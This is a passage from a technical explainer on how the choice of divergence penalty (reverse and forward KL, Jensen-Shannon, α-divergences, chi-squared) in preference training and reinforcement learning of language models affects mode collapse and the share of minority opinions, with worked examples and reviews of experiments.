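The derivation above is incomplete because it considered only responses with positive probability. A probability can't go below zero, so the full condition has an extra term μ(y) ≥ 0 for each response, which can be positive only where the policy's probability is exactly zero. These terms differ between responses and would not cancel. The theorem in *Beyond Reverse KL* therefore requires that the reference model give every response some probability, that f′ be invertible, and that f′ be undefined at u = 0. Both KL directions, the α-divergences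 between them, and Jensen-Shannon meet the conditions on f′. For all of these, f′ goes to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so adding a little probability to a response that has almost vanished always reduces the penalty by more than any loss in reward. No response's probability therefore reaches zero, and every μ(y) is zero.

The chi-squared divergence, f(u) = (u − 1)², fails the last condition because f′(u) = 2(u − 1) is only −2 at u = 0. With two answers and an even reference model, the two values of f′ can differ by at most 4, so the minority answer gets a probability of exactly zero if the reward gap divided by β is larger than 4. In the phone ban example, that happens for every β below about 0.35. An 80/20 split and a 99/1 split then lead to the same policy, which makes it impossible to recover the reward from the policy, as f-DPO needs to do. At β = 1, the minority answer keeps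 a probability of 33%.

Total variation, with f(u) = ½|u − 1|, fails because its f′ has only two values, ½ above u = 1 and −½ below it, and so has no inverse. Moving a share m of the probability from the minority answer to the majority answer adds 1.39m to the expected reward and βm to the penalty. The optimal policy therefore moves all of the minority answer's probability if β is below 1.39 and none of it if β is above 1.39.

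### The 80/20 case under four penalties

Let p be the policy's probability of opposing the ban. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, u is 2(1 − p) for the majority answer and 2p for the minority answer. At β = 0.1, the values of f′(u) for the two answers must differ by (log 4) / 0.1 ≈ 13.86.

Under reverse KL this means log((1 − p)/p) = 13.86, so the odds against the minority answer are 4¹⁰, or about 1,050,000 to 1. Under forward KL the equation is 1/(2p) − 1/(2(1 − p)) = 13.86, which gives p = 0.035. The α-divergence with α = 0.5 gives p = 0.0086, and Jensen-Shannon gives p = 0.0000003. The same calculation for a larger and a smaller β completes the table:

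| Penalty | Minority share at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen-Shannon | 9.6% | 0.00003% | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁹% |
| Reverse KL | 20% | 0.0001% | 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹% |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 22% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| Forward KL | 24% | 3.5% | 0.36% |

If all the responses expressing a view have the same reward, these shares hold for whole views as well as for single responses. They describe the exact optimum, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

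Under reverse KL, dividing β by ten raises the odds against the minority answer to the tenth power, so its share shrinks exponentially in 1/β. Under forward KL, the share falls only about tenfold. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, derive a general ceiling for the forward KL case. They study reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but the algebra is the same. If one option has the highest reward, all the others together get at most

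$$\frac{\beta\,(1 - \text{top option's share in the reference model})}{\text{reward gap between the best and second-best options}}.$$

For the phone ban at β = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.1 × 0.5 / 1.39, or 3.6%, just above the exact 3.5%. With α = 0.5, the share falls with the square of β once β is small enough. Forward KL therefore slows the loss of a minority view but doesn't prevent it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that forward and reverse KL both tend to concentrate probability when the penalty is weak. If developers record only the majority's choice on each pair, the fitted reward gap has no upper limit, and the minority share goes to zero under all four penalties.

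The ceiling also depends on the reference model. If only 1% of its responses opposed the ban, a forward KL penalty at β = 0.1 would leave that view at most 0.07% of the probability.

Jensen-Shannon leaves the minority view the smallest share at every β in the table, although it is often described as a compromise between the two KL directions. For an answer losing probability, u is small and f′ is close to log 2u, so the penalty behaves like reverse KL. For an answer gaining probability, f′ can't exceed log 2, so the losing answer has to fall further to make up the difference. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses the more common definition of Jensen-Shannon, which is half as large as the one used here, so switching to it has the same effect as halving β. The minority share at β = 0.1 would then be about 3 × 10⁻¹¹%.

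### Equal β is not an equal penalty

Comparing the penalties at the same β is somewhat unfair because the same β has a different effect under each one. On a single question, a developer could get the same policy from any penalty in the table by adjusting β. For example, the minority answer gets exactly 20% when β is 1.81 for Jensen-Shannon, 1 for reverse KL, 0.88 for α = 0.5 and 0.74 for forward KL.

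The penalties give different results when the same β applies to many questions. Suppose another question divides raters 95 to 5, again with an even reference model. Reverse KL with β = 1 gives the minority answer 5%, and forward KL with β = 0.74 gives it 11%. With β = 1 and an even reference, reverse KL reproduces every split between two answers, because the optimal policy then has the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. This favors reverse KL for a developer who wants distributional pluralism, but the advantage is limited in practice. Reference models are rarely even, and a β of 1 also weakens the reward's effect on everything else the model is supposed to learn, unless the developer controls variety with a separate entropy weight.

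Changing the penalty is equivalent to changing the reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* derives the conversion: training on a reward r with a forward KL penalty has the same optimum as training with a reverse KL penalty on

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log\big(\Lambda - r(x,y)\big) + \text{constant}.$$

For the phone ban at β = 0.1, forward KL has the same effect as reverse KL would with a reward gap of 0.33 instead of 1.39. A gap of 0.33 corresponds to raters splitting 58 to 42.

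The conversion always preserves the order of the rewards, but it doesn't shrink every gap. It compresses differences among low-reward responses and stretches differences near the top. With only two answers and an even reference, compression wins. With more answers, a minority view can do worse under forward KL. Suppose the reference model declines to take a side in 98% of its responses, supports the ban in 1% and opposes it in 1%. Raters like the two positions almost equally, with rewards only 0.1 apart, and score the refusals 2 points below support. At β = 0.1, the optimal policies are:

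| Penalty | Supports | Opposes | Declines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | 73% | 27% | 0.00001% |
| Forward KL | 94% | 1% | 5% |

Forward KL keeps some probability on responses the reference model already produced often, which here means the refusal that raters disliked. It gives the opposing view far less probability than reverse KL does, even though raters thought that view was nearly as good as the one they preferred. Whether forward KL helps a minority view therefore depends on whether the reference model already expressed it.

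### The 2023 experiments

Wang and colleagues first compared penalties on movie reviews. They trained GPT-2-large on the IMDB dataset, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward, and set β to 0.1 for f-DPO. Their baseline was proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in early RLHF systems, with four penalty strengths from 0.01 to 0.3. For a given divergence from the reference model, f-DPO reached a higher reward than PPO. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs, was lowest with reverse KL and highest with forward KL.

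PPO was also unstable when the forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty was part of the reward. The forward KL penalty on a single response grows very quickly as that response becomes rarer, which makes the expected reward hard for PPO to estimate. Treating the penalty as a separate term in the loss worked better.

The better-known experiment used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model from 2023, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. After training with each penalty, Wang and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. Accuracy in the table is the share of test comparisons in which the trained model's implied reward is higher for the response that people preferred, so guessing would score 50%. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of the responses overlaps, and lower values mean more variety. Distinct-1 and distinct-2 are the proportions of single words and two-word sequences that are different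 from one another. At a sampling temperature of 1, the results were:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.021 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.021 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.026 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.028 | 0.206 |
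| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.027 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.029 | 0.210 |

Wang and colleagues read this as a trade-off between alignment and diversity that developers can adjust through the choice of divergence. The differences in diversity run in the direction the formulas predict, and Jensen-Shannon's result is next to reverse KL's, as its behavior near zero would suggest. But the formulas don't predict the fall in accuracy. At the exact optimum, the implied reward equals the fitted reward plus a constant under every penalty, so all six models should rank the test pairs identically. A model with 54% accuracy has mostly failed to learn the preferences. Some of its extra variety is probably left over from before preference training, but the table doesn't include results from that stage to check this against.

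The accuracy figures are also imprecise. All six are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the test used 256 comparisons. If so, the forward KL model ranked 139 of them correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the differences among the three α values could easily be due to chance.

One explanation for weak learning is that a model can satisfy the forward KL loss while its typical behavior hardly changes. Raising the preferred response's probability, even without limit, adds at most β to the implied reward gap. The rest has to come from making the dispreferred response less likely. At β = 0.1, a gap of log 4 requires only about a fourteenfold drop in that response's probability, or 2.6% per token on average for a 100-token response. For the same gap, DPO has to change the two responses' relative probability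 by a factor of a million, or 13% per token if the whole change falls on the dispreferred response.

The table doesn't measure the range of opinions a model expresses. One reason Wang and colleagues give for looking beyond reverse KL is earlier evidence that RLHF narrows the political views a model expresses, but they didn't test their models on political questions. A model could score well on every diversity column by supporting the phone ban in a hundred different phrasings, while one that opposed the ban in 20% of its answers, always in the same sentence, could score badly.

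Sampling temperature affected word variety more than the penalty did. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 increased the reverse KL model's distinct-2 score from 0.151 to 0.657, while switching to forward KL at temperature 1.0 increased it only to 0.210. Forward KL still had a lower self-BLEU than reverse KL at all three temperatures tested, which means its responses overlapped less in wording.

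Higher accuracy on the HH comparisons did not reliably mean better answers either. When GPT-4 judged answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, it preferred the Jensen-Shannon model to the reverse KL model, even though the reverse KL model was slightly more accurate. The Jensen-Shannon model also did better than the α-divergence model, which did slightly better than the forward KL model. All of these models were weak by current standards. In one printed example, GPT-4 judged the Jensen-Shannon model's answer better than PPO's, even though the Jensen-Shannon answer repeats a sentence about ribosomes until the excerpt cuts off.

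The 2023 result has since become practical advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting with reverse KL, switching to Jensen-Shannon if the model is too conservative, and trying forward KL when diversity is critical, as in creative writing, though it warns that forward KL can lower output quality. The formulas give little support for switching to Jensen-Shannon, since at the same β it leaves a losing answer less probability than reverse KL does.

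### Later reruns and related tests

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, repeated the comparison with the same model and dataset. Every run started from the same supervised fine-tuned model and used the same β, learning rate and batch size. They also measured the starting model. GPT-4 judged each model's responses against the responses people preferred in the dataset and against the starting model's responses.

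| Model | Win rate against preferred responses | Win rate against starting model | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 33.5% | | 3.508 | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| Forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.354 | 0.088 | 0.338 |
| α = 0.1 | 47.5% | 64.0% | 3.125 | 0.123 | 0.332 |
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.801 | 0.145 | 0.336 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 52.0% | 70.0% | 2.723 | 0.139 | 0.299 |
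| Chi-squared | 53.5% | 72.0% | 2.369 | 0.134 | 0.279 |

The entropy values are on a different scale from those of Wang and colleagues, so only the order is comparable. The extra row helps interpret the forward KL result. DPO raised the win rate against preferred responses by 15 points and lowered entropy by 0.71, while forward KL raised the win rate by 1 point and lowered entropy by 0.15. Forward KL kept most of the starting model's variety, but GPT-4's judgments showed almost no improvement against the preferred responses, though it did slightly better against the starting model itself. This supports the suspicion that much of forward KL's diversity comes from weaker learning.

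The α-divergence result is more encouraging. With α = 0.1, the model kept nearly half of the entropy that DPO lost, and its win rate against preferred responses was only a point lower than DPO's. Its win rate against the starting model, however, was 7.5 points lower than DPO's. Kim and colleagues also chose α = 0.1 from four values because it had the best win rate, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. In the phone ban case, the formula gives the minority answer a probability of about 0.01% at α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, which is a hundred times its probability under reverse KL but still close to zero.

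Among the four penalties that the f-DPO theorem covers, the entropies have the same order as the minority shares in the worked example, with Jensen-Shannon lowest and forward KL highest. The order alone can't show whether the penalty or weak learning is responsible, because either would produce it. The chi-squared run, which used a later extension of f-DPO, had the lowest entropy of all and the highest win rates in the table.

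The same experiments also suggest that results depend on how well training fits its target. Kim and colleagues replaced DPO's logistic loss with others that have the same ideal solution but weight the training pairs differently. Their best version won 57.0% of comparisons against preferred responses, with an entropy of 3.010. Both numbers are higher than DPO's, although the penalty, β and the ideal policy were the same. Applied to forward KL, the new loss raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.5% and lowered entropy from 3.354 to 3.237. Better training thus reduced forward KL's variety, as one would expect if some of that variety came from incomplete learning.

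*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) also found a drawback to forward KL, which made learning steadier than reverse KL did but led to lower final performance. The penalty in that comparison measured distance from the recent version of the policy that had generated the training samples, not from a fixed reference model, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether a model keeps the reference model's views.

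Most of the other recent comparisons come from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both KL directions while training with a reverse KL penalty. Raising β shrank the reverse KL sharply, but the forward KL fell much more slowly, which suggests that the policy had dropped some of the reference model's outputs and did not recover them. In the phone ban formula, a larger β restores the minority answer. But real training usually estimates reverse KL from the policy's own samples, so a policy that never produces an answer gets no signal to restore it.

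*The Choice of Divergence* (2025), which tested several penalties on a Llama model, provides the most favorable evidence for changing the penalty. It measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts solves a problem, which falls when a model loses alternative ways of reaching the answer. Training without a penalty severely reduced Pass@k on both the kind of task used in training and other kinds. Reverse KL preserved Pass@k on the training task but did even worse than no penalty on other tasks. Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon preserved it on both. The α-divergences fell in between, and higher α gave higher Pass@k.

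These problems had correct answers, so a wider range of attempts could improve the score, which doesn't apply to a question of opinion like the phone ban. The strong result for Jensen-Shannon is also hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives a losing answer even less probability than reverse KL does at the same β. The training runs may have stopped far from their optimum, or the way the penalty was estimated may have mattered more than its exact solution.

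## When changing the penalty does not prevent collapse

In the phone ban example at β = 0.1, the minority answer's probability falls from 50% in the reference model to 3.5% under forward KL and about one in a million under reverse KL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that such losses follow from the objective itself. Under common settings, the best possible policy concentrates on one kind of high-reward response with either direction of KL, so even perfect training would end in mode collapse. The first version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ranked the type of KL below penalty strength, reward gaps and reference probabilities as a cause. The conference version lists all four together.

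### The ratio between two responses

Take two responses to the same prompt. Under a reverse KL penalty, the optimal policy gives each one its reference probability times e^{r/β}, divided by Z(x). Dividing one probability by the other removes Z(x), and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

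The first term on the right measures how much more likely one response is than the other under the reference model. The second is the difference in their rewards, multiplied by 1/β. No other response affects the ratio.

Suppose the reference model produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the second term is 100, so the higher-reward response becomes e^{100}, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. The policy then almost always produces that response over the other, even though a gap of 0.1 on the Bradley-Terry scale means raters prefer it only 52.5% of the time.

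If the rewards are equal, the second term is zero at every β and the reference model's ratio stays the same. For example, if raters liked both answers equally, a reference model that supports the phone ban four times as often as it opposes it would lead to a policy that does the same. Forward KL also preserves the ratio, because it multiplies each reference probability by β/(Λ − r), which is the same for answers with equal rewards. Lowering β therefore can't make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

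When the reward and the reference model favor different responses, β decides which one wins. The two are equally likely when

$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2) - r(y_1)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

In one simulation with 100 possible outputs, one mode had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives the two modes equal probability at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the lower-reward mode was more likely at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward mode at β = 0.10. A developer who wanted both modes could set β near 0.13, but the right value would be different for another prompt. Raising β to protect variety also makes low-reward answers more likely.

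The table shows how much the direction of KL matters by comparison. For a reference model split evenly between two answers, it lists the largest majority among raters that still leaves the minority answer a given share of the optimal policy.

| Minority answer keeps at least | Penalty | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Reverse KL | 55.5% | 50.05% |
| 10% | Forward KL | 60.9% | 50.1% |
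| 1% | Reverse KL | 61.3% | 50.1% |
| 1% | Forward KL | 99.3% | 51.2% |

If a developer wants the minority answer to keep a tenth of the probability, the maximum reward gap is only about twice as large under forward KL as under reverse KL, while lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 shrinks that maximum a hundredfold. The stronger claim in the first version holds in this case, but it fails if the developer only wants the answer to stay at 1%, because forward KL with β = 0.1 achieves that for almost any split among raters.

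Other papers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with the penalty, every response the reference model can produce keeps some probability in the optimal policy, though that probability could be as low as one in a million. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing expected reward, which a KL penalty can counteract but not remove, and only with careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that outcomes eventually appear in proportion to their rewards. This is awkward for preference data because Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero. Adding 1 to every reward would change the proportions but not the choices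 the model predicts raters will make.

### Why a forward KL penalty is not a forward KL fit

Much of forward KL's reputation for breadth comes from its use in fitting a policy to a target distribution. Fitting a policy to a fixed target h with forward KL works like supervised fine-tuning on samples from h, so an answer that makes up 20% of the target also makes up 20% of the training examples, even if the policy has come to produce it only rarely.

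With a forward KL penalty, the policy maximizes, apart from a constant,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi(y)].$$

The second term is a fit to the reference model, but the first depends on the policy's own samples. For a small increase in the probability of response y, this objective rises at the rate r(y) + βπ_ref(y)/π(y), while a forward KL fit to h improves at the rate h(y)/π(y). Setting the two rates equal, up to a scale factor and a constant c that the probabilities' fixed sum allows, gives

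$$h(y) \propto \pi(y)\,[r(y) + c] + \beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

This "target" contains the policy, so it changes at every training step. GX-Chen and colleagues use this to prove that no fixed target gives the same gradient, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. The target and the policy are equal only at the forward KL optimum, βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), which can give a well-liked answer very little probability.

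### MARA and the meaning of "good"

GX-Chen and colleagues then choose rewards that make the optimal policy broad. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation or MARA, leaves the reward alone for responses below a quality threshold. Among the responses above it, MARA picks an anchor z, the one with the highest probability under the reference model, and gives each of the others the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big].$$

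The bonus is larger for responses that the reference model rarely produces. Under reverse KL, the bonus exactly cancels their disadvantage, so every response above the threshold gets the same optimal probability. In practice, the algorithm picks the anchor from the responses it has just sampled, so it can't give a bonus to an answer that no longer appears among them.

In the first test, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had to generate a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number received a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run settled on a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favored. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often, and accuracy was just as high. MARA helped under both directions of KL.

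The second test used open-ended chat prompts and a reward model instead of a checkable answer. The baselines were GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt, and RLOO, a similar method. Qwen3-1.7B produced ten responses to each test prompt:

| Training | Reward from a separate model | Word-sequence diversity | Embedding diversity | Distinct kinds of answer in ten |
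| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The evidence for more variety in content is modest. The counts in the last column have standard errors of about 0.25, so the reverse KL version's lead over GRPO could be noise, and the forward KL version's lead is borderline. Embedding diversity, which measures differences in meaning, fell below the untrained model's level under every method. However, forward KL did better than reverse KL on every measure in the table, so the direction of the penalty may still matter.

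Suppose a developer used MARA on the phone ban and counted a response as good if it expressed a defensible opinion. If each position had exactly one acceptable wording, and the reference model favored support over opposition 80 to 20, the bonus for opposition at β = 0.1 would be 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14. The policy would support the ban half the time and oppose it half the time. It would do the same if raters split 95 to 5, because differences in reward above the threshold don't affect MARA. This result is closer to giving every defensible position equal probability than to matching the public's 80/20 split.

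A view can be worded in many ways, and MARA equalizes the probabilities of acceptable responses rather than of views. A view with nine times as many acceptable wordings as another would get nine times the probability. Longer responses would also gain probability, since each additional token lowers a response's reference probability and so raises its bonus. To equalize the probabilities of views, a developer would first have to group responses by view.

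Most of the moral judgment would lie in setting the threshold. In the chat experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues set it at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. With a pooled reward, the opposing answer scores log 4 lower than the supporting one, so a strict percentile could exclude every response that opposes the ban. MARA would then protect variety only among responses that support it. Somebody has to use some other means to decide which opinions are defensible before MARA can treat them alike.

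### A theorem about large reward gaps

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues proved that no fixed KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty can prevent concentration when the reward gap is large enough. They state the result for strategies, which are groups of responses that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. For any ε above zero, each penalty has a finite threshold. When the gap between the best and second-best rewards, divided by β, exceeds that threshold, the best strategy gets at least 1 − ε of the probability.

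The proof gives the thresholds. If the best strategy has a share ν in the reference model, they are

$$\text{reverse KL: } \log\frac{(1-\nu)(1-\varepsilon)}{\nu\,\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{forward KL: } \frac{1-\nu}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{Jensen-Shannon: } \frac{\log 2}{\varepsilon}.$$

With an even reference model and ε = 1%, the threshold is 4.6 for reverse KL and 50 for forward KL. With ε = 0.1%, the thresholds are 6.9 and 500. For Jensen-Shannon at ε = 1%, solving for the two-answer optimum directly gives a threshold of about 1.8, lower than for reverse KL. The proof's threshold of 69 overstates how protective this penalty is, because the proof uses only the fact that the divergence can't exceed log 2. For the phone ban, where the gap is 1.39, the minority answer falls below 1% when β drops below 0.30 under reverse KL and below 0.028 under forward KL.

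The theorem doesn't establish whether a developer's β is too small. Huang and colleagues also treat strategies as having fixed rewards, which requires several assumptions about step size and response length that hold only early in training. The three calculations don't depend on those assumptions. They apply to any list of options with fixed rewards, and the options can be opinions.

The training runs fit the theory loosely. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose and then dropped abruptly, whether the researchers used GRPO alone or added a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty. On AIME26, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B scored 43.3% both with GRPO alone and with the KL penalty, and 40.0% with the Jensen-Shannon penalty. It scored 56.7% when the researchers supplied four solution methods for each problem and penalized uneven growth among them. Supplying the methods without this penalty brought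 little or no improvement.

### The case for changing the divergence

*The Choice of Divergence* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to write SQL database queries. Before training, the model attempted each of 8,958 problems eight times. It then trained on reward alone for the 6,710 problems it had solved fewer than six times. For the 2,248 easier problems, it trained on a divergence alone, using correct answers it had produced before training. The reverse KL baseline applied both the reward and the penalty to all the problems.

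In the table below, Bird is the SQL dataset used for training, and Spider is a different SQL dataset. The last column shows the average Pass@k on six sets of mathematics problems, with k between 8 and 64, for models trained only on SQL.

| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics, Pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
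| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Every trained model in the table still lost some Pass@16 on both SQL datasets, and forward KL and Jensen-Shannon outperformed reverse KL mainly outside the training data. Llama showed a similar pattern when trained on mathematics instead. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, reverse KL scored 68.0%, about the same as no penalty (67.7%), while forward KL scored 70.4% and Jensen-Shannon 70.7%.

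The two findings are compatible because the experiment changed much more than the divergence. Minimizing forward KL on stored answers amounts to supervised training on them, and *The Choice of Divergence* describes this as a form of experience replay, in which a model keeps training on its past successes. No reward competes with the divergence on the replayed problems, so the model follows a true forward KL gradient toward a fixed target, its own earlier correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues instead analyze the case where a reward and a penalty act on the same prompt.

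Further tests in the paper suggest that the strength of the divergence and the amount of replay also matter. The Jensen-Shannon results in the table come from a weight of 0.2. At 0.01, the weight of the reverse KL run, Jensen-Shannon scored 68.1% on Bird and 80.8% on Spider at Pass@16, which was worse than reverse KL on Bird and level with it on Spider. Equal weights don't make the two penalties equally strong, but Jensen-Shannon clearly didn't beat reverse KL at every weight. When the researchers used all 8,958 problems for both reward and replay, Pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the untrained model, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO with no penalty.

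A smaller experiment comes closer to the question of opinions. The researchers built a model that solved SQL problems in five different styles, trained it further and sampled 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with a reverse KL penalty, most answers were in one style. Forward KL preserved the styles much better. If the styles were equally successful, then by the log-ratio formula the optimal policy under reverse KL would keep the reference model's mix, so something else must explain why one style dominated.

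d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, offer an explanation. If all correct answers earn the same reward, the objective doesn't favor any of them, but training does. A solution that happens to appear more often gets more reinforcement and then appears more often still. As a solution becomes rare, its expected contribution to the gradient approaches zero, which makes the loss hard to reverse. The same process could account for the runs in which Qwen settled on a single number.

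ModeBench is a set of problems with several correct solutions that a program can tell apart. It measures diversity as the chance that two correct responses use different solutions. After training, diversity fell for Qwen2.5-3B in 14 of 15 comparisons, across three training methods and five kinds of problem. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 unseen Python problems in more than one way. Afterwards, it did so for only 22 in the worst case. Seven leading models already produced a narrow range of solutions. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol answered every graph-coloring problem at the third difficulty level correctly, but eight attempts produced only 1.16 different colorings on average.

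The remedy was again replay, which stores one example of each correct solution and trains on all of them equally often. This increased both accuracy and the variety of solutions at three model sizes. Since replay helped here without a new divergence penalty, it may well also explain much of the improvement in *The Choice of Divergence*.

### The penalty in the code

Developers can't compute the KL divergence over all possible responses, so they estimate it from samples, and the estimate can change which penalty they actually apply. Two estimators are common. For a response y sampled from the policy, let w be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Then

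$$K_1 = -\log w, \qquad K_3 = K_1 + (w - 1).$$

The K₁ and K₃ estimators both average to the reverse KL, and K₃ usually varies less from sample to sample. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that an estimator with the correct average can still give the wrong gradient. The policy affects the reverse KL through both the value of the logarithm and the responses it samples. When developers add an estimate directly to the loss, automatic differentiation accounts only for the first effect.

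For K₁, the remaining term is the average of ∇log π(y) over the policy's samples, which is always zero because probabilities must sum to 1. The penalty then adds noise but no pull toward the reference model, even though the logged KL value is correct.

In K₃, the extra term w supplies the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the forward KL, which Tang and Munos call "reverse". Suppose the reference model opposes the phone ban in 20% of responses and the policy in 0.1%. A sampled response that opposes the ban gets a weight of 0.2/0.001 = 200, and one that supports it gets a weight of about 0.8. Multiplying these weights by the policy's frequencies gives the reference model's 20% and 80%. GRPO as originally published puts K₃ in the loss, so for a one-step choice its penalty is nominally reverse KL but leads to the forward KL optimum. Tang and Munos confirmed this in a small simulation.

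Two methods with the same forward KL gradient on average can have very different effects on a view that has nearly disappeared. If a run samples 16 responses per prompt from the policy, only 1.6% of the groups will contain a response opposing the ban, and that response will have a very large effect on the update. If the policy opposes the ban once in a million responses, the correction will almost never happen. Stored samples from the reference model would still oppose the ban 20% of the time, however rarely the policy does.

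Developers usually apply the K₃ estimator to each token of a response and add up the results. The context before each token comes from the policy, whereas a forward KL over whole responses would use contexts from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that K₃ in the loss doesn't give the gradient of any known divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. Once the policy rarely begins an opposing answer, the penalty rarely affects how such an answer would continue.

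In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with each combination of estimator and placement. When the estimate is in the reward, the training algorithm treats it as a fixed score for each sample.

| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K₁ | Reward | Correct for reverse KL | Stable |
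| K₁ | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K₃ | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K₃ | Loss | Biased | Stable |

"Collapsed" here refers to the training run, not to the variety of answers. The correct gradient gave higher accuracy on mathematics and science questions outside the training data. Shah and colleagues also note that all of these combinations are biased when samples come from an older version of the policy, which is common in large training systems.

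This makes *The Choice of Divergence* even harder to interpret, because its reverse KL baseline followed the standard GRPO implementation. If that means K₃ in the loss, the baseline had a forward KL gradient at each token, and the experiment mainly compared fresh samples from the policy with stored samples from the starting model. Jensen-Shannon penalties can also differ from the divergence they are named after. *DyJR* (2026) applies a Jensen-Shannon penalty to stored successes and acknowledges that filtering for success makes the penalty a surrogate for the true divergence.

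Some recipes have no divergence penalty to change. DAPO, a widely used successor to GRPO, removes the KL term, as do the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Without a penalty, the optimal policy drops every answer that scores below the best, so how much of a minority view survives depends on training details such as sampling, the limits on each update and when the developers stop.

### From checkable answers to opinions

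The algebra applies directly to opinions because it uses only rewards and reference probabilities, and the gradient results for K₁ and K₃ also apply directly. The experimental results need more caution because correct solutions to a problem usually earn the same reward, and variety among them can still disappear. When raters split 80 to 20 on a contested question, the resulting reward gap also pushes the less popular answer down.

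Pass@k is a poor measure of the proportions of views. If we score 64 responses on whether at least one opposes the phone ban, a policy that opposes it 20% of the time will almost always succeed, and one that opposes it 5% of the time will still succeed 96% of the time. The score barely falls even though the minority view has lost three-quarters of its probability. The ModeBench measure depends on proportions, but it is highest for an even split, so a 50/50 split would score higher than the public's 80/20.

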